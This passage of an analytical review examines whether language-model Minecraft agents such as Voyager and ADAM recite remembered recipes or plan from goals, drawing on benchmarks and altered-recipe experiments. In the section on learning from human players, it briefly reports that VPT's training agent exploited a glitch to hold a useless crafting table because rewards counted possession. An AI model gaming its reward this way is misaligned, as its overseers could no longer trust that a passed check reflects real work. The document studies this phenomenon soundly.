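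Wang and colleagues never varied the parts of the experiment that would distinguish reciting, reasoning from goals and following instructions, so an agent doing any of the three could produce the results in the table. In the curriculum prompt, they always asked for rare resources and better materials, and the ultimate goal was always to discover diverse things. The game's rules stayed the same, so remembered recipes always worked. GPT-4 wrote the curriculum in every version that had an automatic one.

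### Four goals in a new world

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the goal themselves. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it 50 iterations to obtain one of four items. GPT-4 broke the goal into subgoals. The published prompts don't include the one for this step, so it isn't clear how much help GPT-4 received.

The four goals share the early part of the tech tree, then diverge. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, a golden sword takes two gold ingots, and a compass takes four iron ingots and some redstone, a mineral. Mining diamonds, gold or redstone requires an iron pickaxe or better. A bucket of lava doesn't require one, because it takes only three iron ingots for the bucket and a pool of lava to fill it from.

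| Goal | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 iterations (3 of 3 runs) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

The version without a skill library is the best evidence of GPT-4's own planning, because stored programs can contain reasoning from earlier runs. It succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts at assigned tasks. Exploring freely, it made no diamond tool in any of three runs of 160 iterations. When Wang and colleagues asked it for a diamond pickaxe, it made one in two of three runs, in less than a third as many iterations.

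The goal clearly affected what the agent gathered, since an agent that followed one fixed order of progress at its usual pace would not have sped up like this. The result fits reasoning from the goal, in which GPT-4 works out what a diamond pickaxe requires and leaves out the sheep, fish and flowers. It also fits an agent that has memorized a separate guide for each of these ordinary items.

AutoGPT without the skill library failed all 12 attempts, even though GPT-4 chose its subgoals too. It probably failed because it moved on to the next subgoal whenever a program ran without an error, whether or not the agent had obtained anything. It could therefore try to craft a pickaxe without wood even if its plan was correct.

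### Copper swords, acacia axes and cobblestone fuel

GPT-4's mistakes sometimes reveal more than its successes, because a correct task could come from memory, reasoning or the game itself. Wang and colleagues report that the automatic curriculum occasionally included tasks to craft a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in the game at the time.

The game had no copper sword, so GPT-4 can't have learned of one by playing and wouldn't have found one on a list of the game's items. It probably extended a pattern, since Minecraft had stone, iron, golden and diamond swords, and copper ore smelts into ingots just as iron and gold do. Voyager's item lists include copper ingots in all three runs, and it prompted GPT-4 for something new and for equipment in better materials, which a copper sword would have satisfied.

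GPT-4 could also have been recalling a real item from the wrong version of the game. Players had made modified versions of Minecraft with copper tools, and GPT-4 had probably read about some of them. Either way, the proposal came from text and not from the rules of the game Voyager was playing.

GPT-4 made a similar error in code when it wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe" (acacia is one of the game's types of tree). The program stopped because no item had that name. GPT-4 had guessed the name by analogy, since many wooden things in Minecraft are named after their tree, including the birch boat and jungle slab in Voyager's own lists. Axes are an exception, and any kind of plank makes a "wooden axe". After reading the error, GPT-4 changed the name to "wooden axe" and kept the materials, three acacia planks and two sticks, which were correct.

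GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which doesn't work. The mistake may come from writing about the game, where "cobblestone" and "furnace" often occur together because players build furnaces from cobblestone. Learning from play should correct the mistake, but it persists partly because Voyager clears the game's messages before each new task. A failed attempt to burn cobblestone could leave no record an hour later, unless a stored program reflected the result.

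These errors count against the simple view that a model only recites sequences it has read. A model that proposes a copper sword is generalizing from patterns in text about what Minecraft items are usually like, and nothing in the game had indicated that copper makes swords. We can think of this as reasoning from a false belief, which is compatible with gathering resources by reasoning from goals.

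The copper sword has since become a real item. Minecraft's Java edition gained copper equipment in version 1.21.9, released on 30 September 2025 according to wiki.ronlab.site's *The Copper Age*, and TechWiser (2025) lists a copper sword among the new tools. A researcher who repeats the experiment on a current version of the game can't count a copper sword as a made-up item. A model trained on older text might now produce the opposite error, a claim that copper swords don't exist.

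### The same order without reading about it

Voyager's most visible achievement is that it progressed from wood to stone to iron, and in one run to diamond. Agents that were never trained on text about Minecraft can help us judge whether this order is evidence of anything.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent trained without text, recordings of human play or a curriculum. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, and improves its behaviour by practising on the predictions. In Minecraft it receives a small image of the view ahead, its inventory, its health and a few similar readings. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies for 100 million steps each. All ten found at least one diamond, but at the end of training they found diamonds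 in only 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes of play each.

DreamerV3 did get help from its rewards. It earned one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode: four raw materials (logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds), three processed ones (planks, sticks and iron ingots), a crafting table, a furnace, and pickaxes of wood, stone and iron. The list came from the MineRL competition, in which people had already worked out what obtaining a diamond requires. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) reports that later items earned exponentially larger rewards in the competition, but Hafner and colleagues made all the rewards equal.

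The intermediate rewards matter because DreamerV3 cares much less about distant rewards than near ones. It tries to maximize the sum

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.997,

where each r is the reward at one step and there are 20 steps in a second. A reward one minute away is multiplied by 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.03. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and at that distance the factor is 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³². A diamond at the end of the game would give the agent practically no reason to chop down a tree at the start. People supplied stepping stones that were close enough together for the agent to learn from.

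A log and an iron pickaxe were each worth one point whenever the agent got them, so the order came from the game's rules rather than the rewards. If an agent makes everything itself from raw materials, it can craft its first sticks before or after its crafting table. It can build its furnace at any time between mining cobblestone and smelting iron, which gives three positions relative to the stone pickaxe and the iron ore. The rest of the order is fixed, so the rules allow only 2 × 3 = 6 of the about 479 million ways to arrange the twelve items.

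Wang and colleagues' handwritten curriculum and the MineRL list differ only in whether the furnace comes before or after the iron ore, which shows how little is left to decide. Any agent that reaches a diamond by crafting its own tools will look as though it has read a guide. Other reinforcement-learning methods that Hafner and colleagues tested also reached the iron pickaxe, though they never found a diamond.

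DreamerV3 also gathers resources as a means to an end. Its first piece of cobblestone earns a point, but the next ten earn nothing and are worth mining only because they lead to a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The agent learned this from reward, without any written knowledge. It also doesn't reason backward while it plays, because one of its networks picks each action directly without searching ahead. So an agent can gather resources as a means to an end without reciting a guide or working out a plan on the spot.

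### Learning the order from human players

VPT obtained the same items in nearly the opposite way. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained it on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so Baker and colleagues first trained another model to infer the actions from the images. VPT then learned to predict what a human player would do next.

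At this stage VPT had no goal. Nobody could ask it for an item, and it earned no rewards. It continued playing as a person might, collecting logs and making planks. Occasionally it made crafting tables, about 0.19 an hour compared with 5.44 for skilled players. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on recordings of people who had ten minutes to build a basic house. After that it also made wooden tools, mined cobblestone and made stone tools.

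This version of VPT learned from human examples without rewards, which is about as close to recitation as an agent can come, even though it copied actions instead of words. DreamerV3 learned from rewards and had no human examples, yet both agents went from wood to stone. If Voyager does the same, we can't infer from that whether GPT-4 is imitating people or pursuing a goal.

Baker and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train VPT to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward that in effect gave the agent the result of their own backward reasoning. They started at the pickaxe and worked back through the tech tree, adding each item's requirements and roughly how many a player would gather. They also added coal and torches, which are useful but not strictly necessary.

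The best version of VPT made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a later study of how VPT works internally, gives similar figures. An agent with the same rewards but no training on videos never learned to collect logs reliably. VPT had to operate the game with a mouse and keyboard, and cutting one log took 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that acted at random almost never reached the first reward. Training on human examples made the early steps likely enough that the agent could earn rewards and learn from them.

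According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent in VPT's training found a glitch that put a crafting table in its inventory without properly crafting it. The table didn't work, so it was useless for making a pickaxe, but the glitch was a good solution because the training rewarded having the item. Voyager's prompt asks for discoveries and its critic usually checks the inventory, which raises the same question of whether the agent gathers items to use them or only to have them.

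Human influence remains in more recent work. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from a fixed set of recordings, first imitating the recorded actions for a number of separate tasks and then practising inside its world model. Of the agents discussed here that obtained diamonds, DreamerV3 is still the clearest example of one that learned without demonstrations.

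### Items that nothing required

The game's rules force most of the order in which items are collected, so what Voyager collected when it had a choice is better evidence. Its three item lists share 32 kinds of item, counting all logs as one kind and all planks as another. Eleven of these are the MineRL items up to the iron pickaxe, which any agent would need to get a diamond. The other 21 include mutton, wool, copper ingots, an iron sword, a shield and a full set of iron armour.

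The armour is the most telling because it takes so much iron. A helmet takes five ingots, a chestplate eight, leggings seven and boots four, for a total of 24. An iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds, takes three. Assuming the agent crafted the armour, it used eight times as much iron on it as it needed for the pickaxe. Two of the three runs ended with a full set of armour and no diamond.

An agent reasoning back from the goal of a diamond would probably not spend its iron this way. Armour does protect an agent underground, but Voyager needed that protection less than a human player would because it kept its inventory when it died. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for better equipment and new discoveries, and four pieces of armour provide both. Much of Voyager's gathering beyond the basic tools therefore seems to follow the prompt's instructions, with GPT-4's knowledge of the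 game supplying the details.

AutoGPT is a rough comparison, because its instruction was to get as many items as possible, with no mention of upgrades. Its item lists include iron pickaxes in two runs and an iron axe in one of them, but no armour. This is what we would expect if the request for better equipment led Voyager to make armour. But AutoGPT also collected items much more slowly, and it may have run out of iterations before it had enough iron for armour.

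## How well language models know the recipes, and agents that are handed them

Reciting an order of progress through the game and reasoning from a goal both depend on recall, the ability to state correctly what a single item requires. Reasoning from a goal also takes chaining, which means linking recipes from the goal back to raw materials and adding up the quantities.

A model could know that a crafting table takes four planks and a pickaxe takes two sticks, yet fail to work out that an iron pickaxe takes three logs in all. Another might remember no recipes but combine them correctly when given them.

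### Asking for facts one at a time

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested language models' recall with MC-QA, a set of 754 questions based on the recipes in version 1.19 of the game. Each question follows three worked examples and asks which materials an item requires. The model can list the materials in any order and doesn't have to give quantities. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than open models, though training on the recipe questions improved the open models' scores.

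A model can sometimes answer correctly without remembering the recipe. In Yu and Lu's sample prompt, one worked example shows that a birch boat and a chest make a birch chest boat. The next question is what makes an acacia chest boat, which a model could answer by changing "birch" to "acacia".

Common sense can also replace some knowledge of the game. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, includes a prompt for judging whether someone who has never played could work out how to do a task. The prompt's examples treat mining iron ore and smelting iron as common sense, because people do both in the real world. They treat how to build a portal to the Nether, another dimension in the game, as specific knowledge. They do the same for the rule that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, because that rule doesn't apply to real mining.

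*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer models more broadly, putting 700 questions based on the Minecraft Wiki to 27 language models. The models averaged 24.3% from memory and 68.5% when given five passages from the wiki with each question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest from memory, at 54.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 37.7%.

These scores probably understate how well models know the tech tree, because the questions cover the whole game, including what a skeleton horse drops when it dies. The 27 models also don't include the flagship models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

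Thirteen of the models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. When they answered from memory, reasoning changed most of their scores by less than five percentage points in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 23.8% to 38.5%, but it also attempted many more questions. So reasoning mostly didn't make up for facts the models couldn't recall.

Thakur and colleagues also asked 300 questions about additions to the game that the wiki documented after March 2025. Without the wiki, 32.4% of the answers were that the item or feature didn't exist. Even with passages from the older wiki, the model Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognized item. The game now has copper horse armour, and an older model might make the same kind of error about copper swords.

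### A guessed tech tree that play corrects

In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) asked a language model for the whole dependency graph before their agent, DECKARD, started to learn. They used Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model that predates GPT-4. For each of 391 items, Codex gave the recipe, the tool needed to collect the item, and whether making it requires a crafting table or furnace. The prompt included completed entries for a diamond and a diamond pickaxe.

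| What Codex had to get right | All 391 items | The 37 items in the tool tech tree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players collect the item or craft it | 57% | 100% |
| Whether it takes a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| The ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| The ingredients and their quantities | 55% | 69% |

Codex's answers were much more accurate for tools than for the rest of the game, as we would expect if it learned from guides that repeat the tech tree. But for 12% of the tools, it gave the right ingredients in the wrong quantities.

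Small errors in recalling recipes add up when an agent has to chain them. Making an iron pickaxe from nothing requires eight crafted or smelted items, from planks to the pickaxe itself. If Codex had a 69% chance of getting each one exactly right, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The true figure was probably higher, because most of these recipes are among the best known in the game.

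DECKARD doesn't assume the guessed graph is right. It alternates between two phases, which Nottingham and colleagues call Dream and Wake. In the Dream phase, code looks for items on the predicted path to the goal that are one step beyond what the agent has already obtained. Suppose the agent can make planks and its goal is a wooden pickaxe. In the graph, planks lead to both sticks and doors, but only sticks lead to the pickaxe, so the code ignores doors.

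In the Wake phase, the agent tries to get the chosen item. For each item it has to collect, it trains a separate small add-on to VPT, the agent trained on videos of human play. If it succeeds, the code marks the item as verified and corrects the graph where necessary. For example, Codex wrongly predicted that players could collect glass without tools or crafting, and DECKARD found the correct recipe by playing. If the agent keeps failing, it starts to explore from other items too.

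DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps of play with Codex's graph and 32 million without it. It took longer without the graph because it learned to collect an average of fifteen different materials, most of which it didn't need. Nottingham and colleagues also added or deleted arrows in a correct graph, and DECKARD still learned faster with these damaged graphs than with no graph from a language model.

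What Codex recalled therefore saved DECKARD a great deal of exploration, even when some of it was wrong. But DECKARD used Codex only before play began, and ordinary code did the reasoning from the goal.

### Crafting from a given inventory

In the benchmark *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), the language model has to chain the recipes itself. Each task starts with an inventory that contains the necessary materials and 4, 8 or 16 unrelated items, so the model doesn't explore or mine. It has at most 30 steps to craft the goal item by moving items into the right squares of the crafting grid and smelting where necessary. To make a green bed, for example, it smelts a cactus into green dye and then combines the dye with a white bed.

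Dagan and colleagues also let models write down thoughts between actions or search for recipes. A search always returns the correct recipe, including where each ingredient goes in the grid.

| Model | Crafting actions only | With written thoughts | With thoughts and recipe search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 20% | 52% |
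| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 26% | 67% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 27% | 20% | 30% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparisons between columns are now more useful than the success rates themselves. Recipe search raised the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 26% to 67%, so the model could often carry out a plan it couldn't have made from memory. Some of the improvement may come from learning where to place ingredients, which Voyager's crafting function handles automatically.

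Accurate recipes helped other models much less. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini still failed more than three quarters of the tasks. Qwen3 searched less than once per task on average, so it may not have looked up what it needed. But GPT-4o mini made nearly two searches per task, and Llama 3.1 8B searched more than the 70B model. Llama 3.1 8B, at least, seems to have had trouble using recipes rather than getting them.

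Longer tasks were also harder. With recipe search, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 91% of the easy tasks, 83% of the medium ones and 31% of the hard ones, which involve more items and recipes. It may have failed some hard tasks by running out of steps, since its successful plans took about four more actions than those of Dagan and colleagues' planning program.

Dagan and colleagues made about 17% of the tasks unsolvable by removing key materials. In some runs, the model could declare a task impossible. These tasks are a useful test of reasoning from a goal, because a model that works backward can identify a missing material before it starts, while one that recites a familiar routine may not detect the problem until it gets stuck.

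Dagan and colleagues scored these declarations with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses unsolvable tasks or gives up on solvable ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 without recipe search and 0.71 with it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 with search, hardly better than if it had given up on every task. Because 20 of the 117 test tasks were unsolvable, always giving up would score 2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 97), or about 0.29.

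Training can also improve results without making a model more flexible. Dagan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,145 solutions from their planning program, which raised its success rate from 4% to 40%. But the trained model almost never searched for a recipe when it could, and it never declared a task impossible. It had learned to produce solutions like those in its training data, including for some items it hadn't trained on, but not to check whether a solution existed.

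TextCraft, another crafting test, removes most of the need for recall by putting recipes in the prompt. *Multi²* (2026) describes the test as having 200 tasks whose recipes depend on one another to a depth of two to four. The model must pick the useful recipes, such as those for a polished blackstone wall, from a list that also includes recipes for blackstone slabs and stairs. A prompt printed in *BiPACE* (2026) also includes an instruction not to invent recipes. A model could still recognize the items from its training text.

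### How an agent expands a goal into materials

Some Minecraft agents receive recipes from outside the language model. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses text-based knowledge and memory. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (Leung, Wang and Shen, 2025) explains that the agent's knowledge comes from the Minecraft Wiki and the game's recipes.

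The agent in *JARVIS-1* (2023) has the recipes built in, according to Yu and Lu. It also keeps a memory of earlier play and retrieves successful runs from similar situations. It completed the diamond pickaxe task up to five times as often as VPT. If the comparison is with VPT's best result of 2.5%, JARVIS-1 succeeded about one time in eight. An agent can therefore have all the recipes and still usually fail, perhaps because it can't find the materials or carry out its plan.

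Leung and colleagues' own method is the clearest example of how the work can be divided. It uses a goal-oriented graph, a dependency graph in which each node is a goal, such as "craft planks", and lists the tools and materials that goal requires. The table traces a request for a diamond axe.

| Step | What does it | Result for a diamond axe |
|---|---|---|
| Read 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files and extract goals, before any play | Language model (GPT-4o mini) | Separate goals for the axe, each pickaxe, planks, sticks and so on |
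| Merge duplicate goals and link each goal to the goals that supply its requirements | Code, using embeddings | A graph of 703 goals and 1,653 links |
| Find the three goals whose names best match the request | Code, using embeddings | A short list of candidates |
| Choose the goal that was meant | Language model | "Craft a diamond axe" |
| Follow the links backward and skip any that lead in a circle | Code | Diamonds require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to logs |
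| Total the materials and tools | Code | A list that includes 3 diamonds, 3 iron ore and 11 cobblestone |
| Write a plan in order | Language model | Sixteen steps, from chopping a tree to crafting the axe |
| Carry out the plan | STEVE-1, a controller that turns short instructions into mouse and keyboard actions | The agent plays the game |

The quantities are nearly the same as for an iron pickaxe, which the agent has to make first. The axe adds three diamonds and two sticks, for a total of eight sticks, or exactly two batches. The plan calls for four logs instead of three, and the extra log can help fuel the furnace.

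If the agent lacks something while carrying out the plan, the game reports the missing item and quantity. Code works out what that item requires, and the language model writes additional steps.

Code does the backward reasoning, as in DECKARD and XENON, so the agent's success is little evidence of whether a language model would reason the same way on its own.

### When the model has to add up the materials

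Leung and colleagues compared their method with three others on 66 tasks, running each task 30 times. The first gave the language model example plans but no extra knowledge. The second used GraphRAG, a general method for retrieving related facts, with the same wiki pages and recipes as the goal-oriented graph. The third used code to list materials from the recipe files alone. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 90 billion parameters.

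| Type of task | No extra knowledge | Facts from GraphRAG | Materials from recipe files | Goal-oriented graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 84% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Stone | 57% | 38% | 47% | 80% |
| Iron | 20% | 19% | 54% | 74% |
| Gold | 8% | 0% | 6% | 72% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

GraphRAG drew on the same texts as the goal-oriented graph but did no better than the model working from memory. Leung and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant facts in the search results. A search about stone, for example, can return many of the things players make from it, and the model has to pick out and connect the few that matter.

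With no extra knowledge, Llama 3.2 Vision planned a diamond axe in the right order, from wood through stone and iron to diamond, but got the quantities wrong. It planned only four sticks, enough for two of the four tools, and two pieces of iron ore, when an iron pickaxe takes three. The model may have misremembered the iron recipe, but the stick shortage looks like a chaining error, because the model included every tool in the plan without adding up the sticks they required.

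The model made another error when it received the list of materials from the recipe files. It added a step to smelt the diamonds after mining them, which is unnecessary and impossible. It may have been generalizing from iron and gold, as GPT-4 may have done when it proposed a copper sword.

Leung and colleagues also tested plans without running them in the game. They gave three language models the part of the graph leading to the goal, the list of total materials, both or neither. Without the list, 14% to 37% of each model's plans could have achieved their goals, and adding the graph alone didn't reliably help. With the list, 83% to 100% could have.

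The graph already contained the requirements for each step, which was enough information to calculate the totals. The models succeeded much more often when code did that calculation for them. This is the best evidence that these models could be given the right recipes and still fail to chain them.

Chaining can also be correct when the recipes are wrong. Leung and colleagues built another version of the graph from recipes that a language model had rewritten as ordinary prose. Some goals in this version were missing requirements such as furnace fuel, so the code worked backward correctly but produced incomplete lists of materials.

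### Current models and hidden ore

Newer models get much further in the full game. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six recent language models in the same agent and asked them to progress toward activating an End portal, a goal well beyond diamond. The three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) reached diamond within an hour of game time in 76% to 94% of runs when they had tools that could locate ore anywhere in the surrounding area, even underground and out of sight.

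To get that far, an agent must obtain the right tools and materials in a workable order. The older models' failures on Plancraft and the diamond axe are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. But Yi and colleagues' result doesn't measure recall and chaining separately, and the rules were familiar, so an agent could have succeeded by following a remembered guide.

When Yi and colleagues restricted the tools to what the agent had seen or touched, the same three models reached diamond in only 32% to 40% of runs. The models knew the recipes equally well in both conditions, and the difference came mainly from having to search for ore. This is another reason not to treat failure to reach diamond as a sign of poor planning.

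Voyager's tools are the less restricted kind. When GPT-4 writes a program to mine iron, the mining function can find iron ore behind solid rock and send the agent to it, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out where nearby iron is.

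## ADAM: what happened to Voyager when the recipes were changed

In the ordinary game, remembered recipes are correct, so an agent can succeed by reciting them or by reasoning from them. In 2024, Yu and Lu changed some of Minecraft's recipes, so remembered ones were no longer always correct. They ran Voyager in both versions and compared it with ADAM, an agent they built to learn the rules by experiment. Voyager made iron tools in all three runs with the ordinary recipes and in none of the three runs with changed recipes.

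Changing the recipes is probably the most direct test of whether a Voyager-style agent is reciting, but what the test shows depends on how the two agents could learn the new rules.

### How ADAM learns a recipe

Yu and Lu wrote 41 actions for ADAM, such as gathering logs and crafting planks. They replaced each action's name with a letter, so the language model can't tell from the name what the action does, but they left the names of items visible.

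ADAM starts with a single action, gathering logs, and unlocks more by getting certain items. For example, a log unlocks crafting planks, and a mining tool unlocks mining. The order in which actions unlock therefore gives ADAM some guidance, even without the actions' names.

To study an action, ADAM starts a copy of the game with every kind of item it has encountered so far in its inventory. It performs the action several times, because the results vary, and records which items it used up and which it gained. In one of Yu and Lu's examples, an attempt to mine redstone sometimes yields redstone and sometimes only granite.

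GPT-4-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, reads these records and guesses which items the action requires and what it produces. ADAM then checks the guess by repeating the action with only the guessed items. If the expected product never appears, the guess is missing something, and GPT-4-turbo has to try again. If the product does appear, ADAM removes one item at a time to find any that aren't needed. The order of these checks matters because removing items can't reveal a missing one.

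Yu and Lu illustrate the process with planks. GPT-4-turbo predicts that making them requires a log and a crafting table, but a player doesn't need the table.

| Inventory at the start | Result of the action | What ADAM concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Log and crafting table | Planks | The guess includes everything the action needs |
| Crafting table only | No planks in any attempt | Planks require a log, so the arrow from log to planks stays |
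| Log only | Planks | Planks don't require a crafting table, so ADAM deletes that arrow |

The wrong guess probably comes from the prompt. One of its worked examples states that crafting requires a crafting table as well as the raw materials, and GPT-4-turbo's answer about planks repeats this almost word for word. The example is only an illustration, since in a real run ADAM would make its first planks before seeing a crafting table.

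ADAM deletes an arrow if the action succeeds even once without the item, and keeps it only if every attempt fails. This makes sense because one success proves that the item wasn't necessary, while an action can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of ore nearby.

The method can go wrong when one item can replace another. A furnace burns either coal or planks. If GPT-4-turbo's guess includes both, smelting still works when either is removed alone. By Yu and Lu's rule, ADAM would then delete both arrows and conclude that smelting takes no fuel. So the removals work best when the guess is already short.

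ADAM combines the results for all its actions into a dependency graph. The correct graph has 32 arrows, and ADAM's version differed from it by two on average.

Once the graph includes the goal, ADAM starts again from an empty inventory, and the language model uses the graph to break the goal into steps. In DECKARD and XENON, ordinary code works backward from the goal instead. ADAM's performance under altered rules is therefore some evidence that a language model can plan from a goal when the rules are unfamiliar. But the graph gives the model every link it needs, and Yu and Lu didn't test this planning step separately.

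### Which rules changed

Yu and Lu present the altered tech tree as a diagram of item icons, with red arrows for the dependencies they removed and blue arrows for the ones they added. The paper doesn't list the changes in words, and the instructions published with ADAM's code cover only the ordinary game. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to reconstruct the new recipes from the diagram.

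Voyager took more than ten times as long to make its first wooden tool in the altered game. Removing a dependency wouldn't make its old plans fail, so at least one new requirement probably applied to wooden tools or to something they depend on, such as planks, sticks or the crafting table.

### Voyager's results under both sets of rules

Yu and Lu ran each agent three times in each version of the game, for up to 200 steps. All the agents used the same GPT-4-turbo model. Yu and Lu also tested "Voyager Guided", a version whose curriculum includes tasks from the comparison, such as obtaining diamonds. The table shows the average number of steps and, in brackets, how many runs succeeded.

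| Agent | Recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Ordinary | 8 (3 of 3) | 10 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 113 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager | Altered | 95 (2 of 3) | 152 (2 of 3) | none | none |
| Voyager Guided | Ordinary | 7 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 24 (3 of 3) | 75 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager Guided | Altered | 108 (2 of 3) | 176 (1 of 3) | none | none |
| ADAM | Ordinary | 23 (3 of 3) | 33 (3 of 3) | 53 (3 of 3) | 68 (3 of 3) |
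| ADAM | Altered | 28 (3 of 3) | 52 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 109 (2 of 3) |

The averages appear to cover only the successful runs, which makes Voyager's results in the altered game look better than they were. In one run, Voyager made no wooden tool in 200 steps. Counting that run as 200 steps would raise the average from 95 to 130.

The step limit partly explains why Voyager made no iron tools. Voyager made its first stone tool after 152 steps on average, which left 48. In the ordinary game, it needed about 17 steps to go from stone tools to iron ones. None of the agents that Yu and Lu compared with ADAM got beyond raw iron in the altered game, but they might have in a longer run.

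Voyager had only three runs in each version of the game, and it made iron tools in all three ordinary runs and none of the altered ones. If we shuffled those six results at random, all three successes would land in the ordinary game one time in 20. Chance is a much less likely explanation once we include Voyager Guided. Together the two agents made iron tools in all six ordinary runs and none of the six altered ones, a split that random shuffling would produce one time in 924. But ADAM's fall from three diamonds to two could easily be luck.

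Voyager Guided also shows that giving the agent a goal wasn't enough. In the ordinary game, adding diamonds to the curriculum cut the average number of steps to get one from 113 to 75. In the altered game, the guided version was no faster than the standard one, even at making wooden tools. A goal can help an agent skip unnecessary items only if the agent knows which items are necessary.

### How Voyager lost its lead

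Yu and Lu also tested ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. They gave these agents ADAM's system for trying actions and recording the results, but not its removal tests. None of the three agents made iron tools in either version of the game.

| Agent | Wooden tool, ordinary recipes | Wooden tool, altered recipes | Stone tool, ordinary recipes | Stone tool, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 8 (3 of 3) | 95 (2 of 3) | 10 (3 of 3) | 152 (2 of 3) |
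| ReAct | 51 (2 of 3) | 91 (2 of 3) | 96 (1 of 3) | 139 (1 of 3) |
| Reflexion | 60 (3 of 3) | 76 (2 of 3) | 122 (2 of 3) | 120 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2 of 3) | 82 (2 of 3) | 103 (2 of 3) | 124 (1 of 3) |

In the ordinary game, Voyager made stone tools about ten times as fast as the other three agents, but in the altered game its successful runs took slightly longer than theirs. There were too few runs for the small differences in the altered game to mean much, but the loss of a tenfold lead is hard to explain by chance.

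So Voyager's speed depended heavily on having the right recipes. If it had mostly worked out the rules as it played, it should have kept more of its lead. But this dependence doesn't show that it was reciting, since an agent that reasons from its goals needs correct recipes too.

### Voyager was misinformed as well as out of date

Yu and Lu kept Voyager's error messages about missing materials in the altered game, and they acknowledge that the messages might not match the new recipes. A mismatched message could lead the agent to look for the wrong ingredient.

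Suppose the altered rules required three blocks of dirt for a wooden pickaxe instead of three planks. (This is an invented example, not one of Yu and Lu's changes.) GPT-4-turbo has learned that the pickaxe takes planks. It tries to make one with too few planks and gets a message that it needs more. It mines a log, makes the planks and fails again. An agent that was reciting would do the same, but each decision here is a reasonable response to the evidence.

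Other parts of Voyager may have repeated the old recipes. The critic's prompt includes the ordinary recipe for a wooden pickaxe, and Yu and Lu don't mention changing it. Voyager's crafting function may also have still looked up the old recipes, in which case GPT-4-turbo would have needed to write its own crafting code to use a new one, even after guessing it correctly.

Voyager could also lose what it learned from a failed attempt when it cleared the game's messages between tasks, whereas ADAM keeps a graph of every dependency it has confirmed.

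Voyager eventually made wooden tools in two of its three altered runs. GPT-4-turbo may have worked out a new recipe from its failures, or the agent may have happened to be carrying the right item when it tried again. Yu and Lu report the number of steps but not what Voyager proposed at each one, so we can't tell which happened.

Yu and Lu describe the altered game as one in which no prior knowledge is available, but GPT-4-turbo did have prior knowledge, and some of it was false. A model that is sure pickaxes take planks has little reason to try dirt, which a model with no beliefs about pickaxes might try fairly early. We would therefore expect Voyager to fail whether it was reciting or reasoning from false beliefs that the game kept confirming.

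### ADAM's advantages in the altered game

ADAM succeeded more often, but its task was easier in some ways. Yu and Lu had prepared all 41 actions, so ADAM didn't have to think of things to make or write code to make them.

The items that ADAM receives for its experiments help even more. If a wooden pickaxe required dirt and ADAM had already dug some up, it would have dirt in its inventory the first time it tried to make the pickaxe. The attempt would succeed, and the record would show that it used up dirt. Voyager would have to suspect that dirt was needed and get some before trying the recipe.

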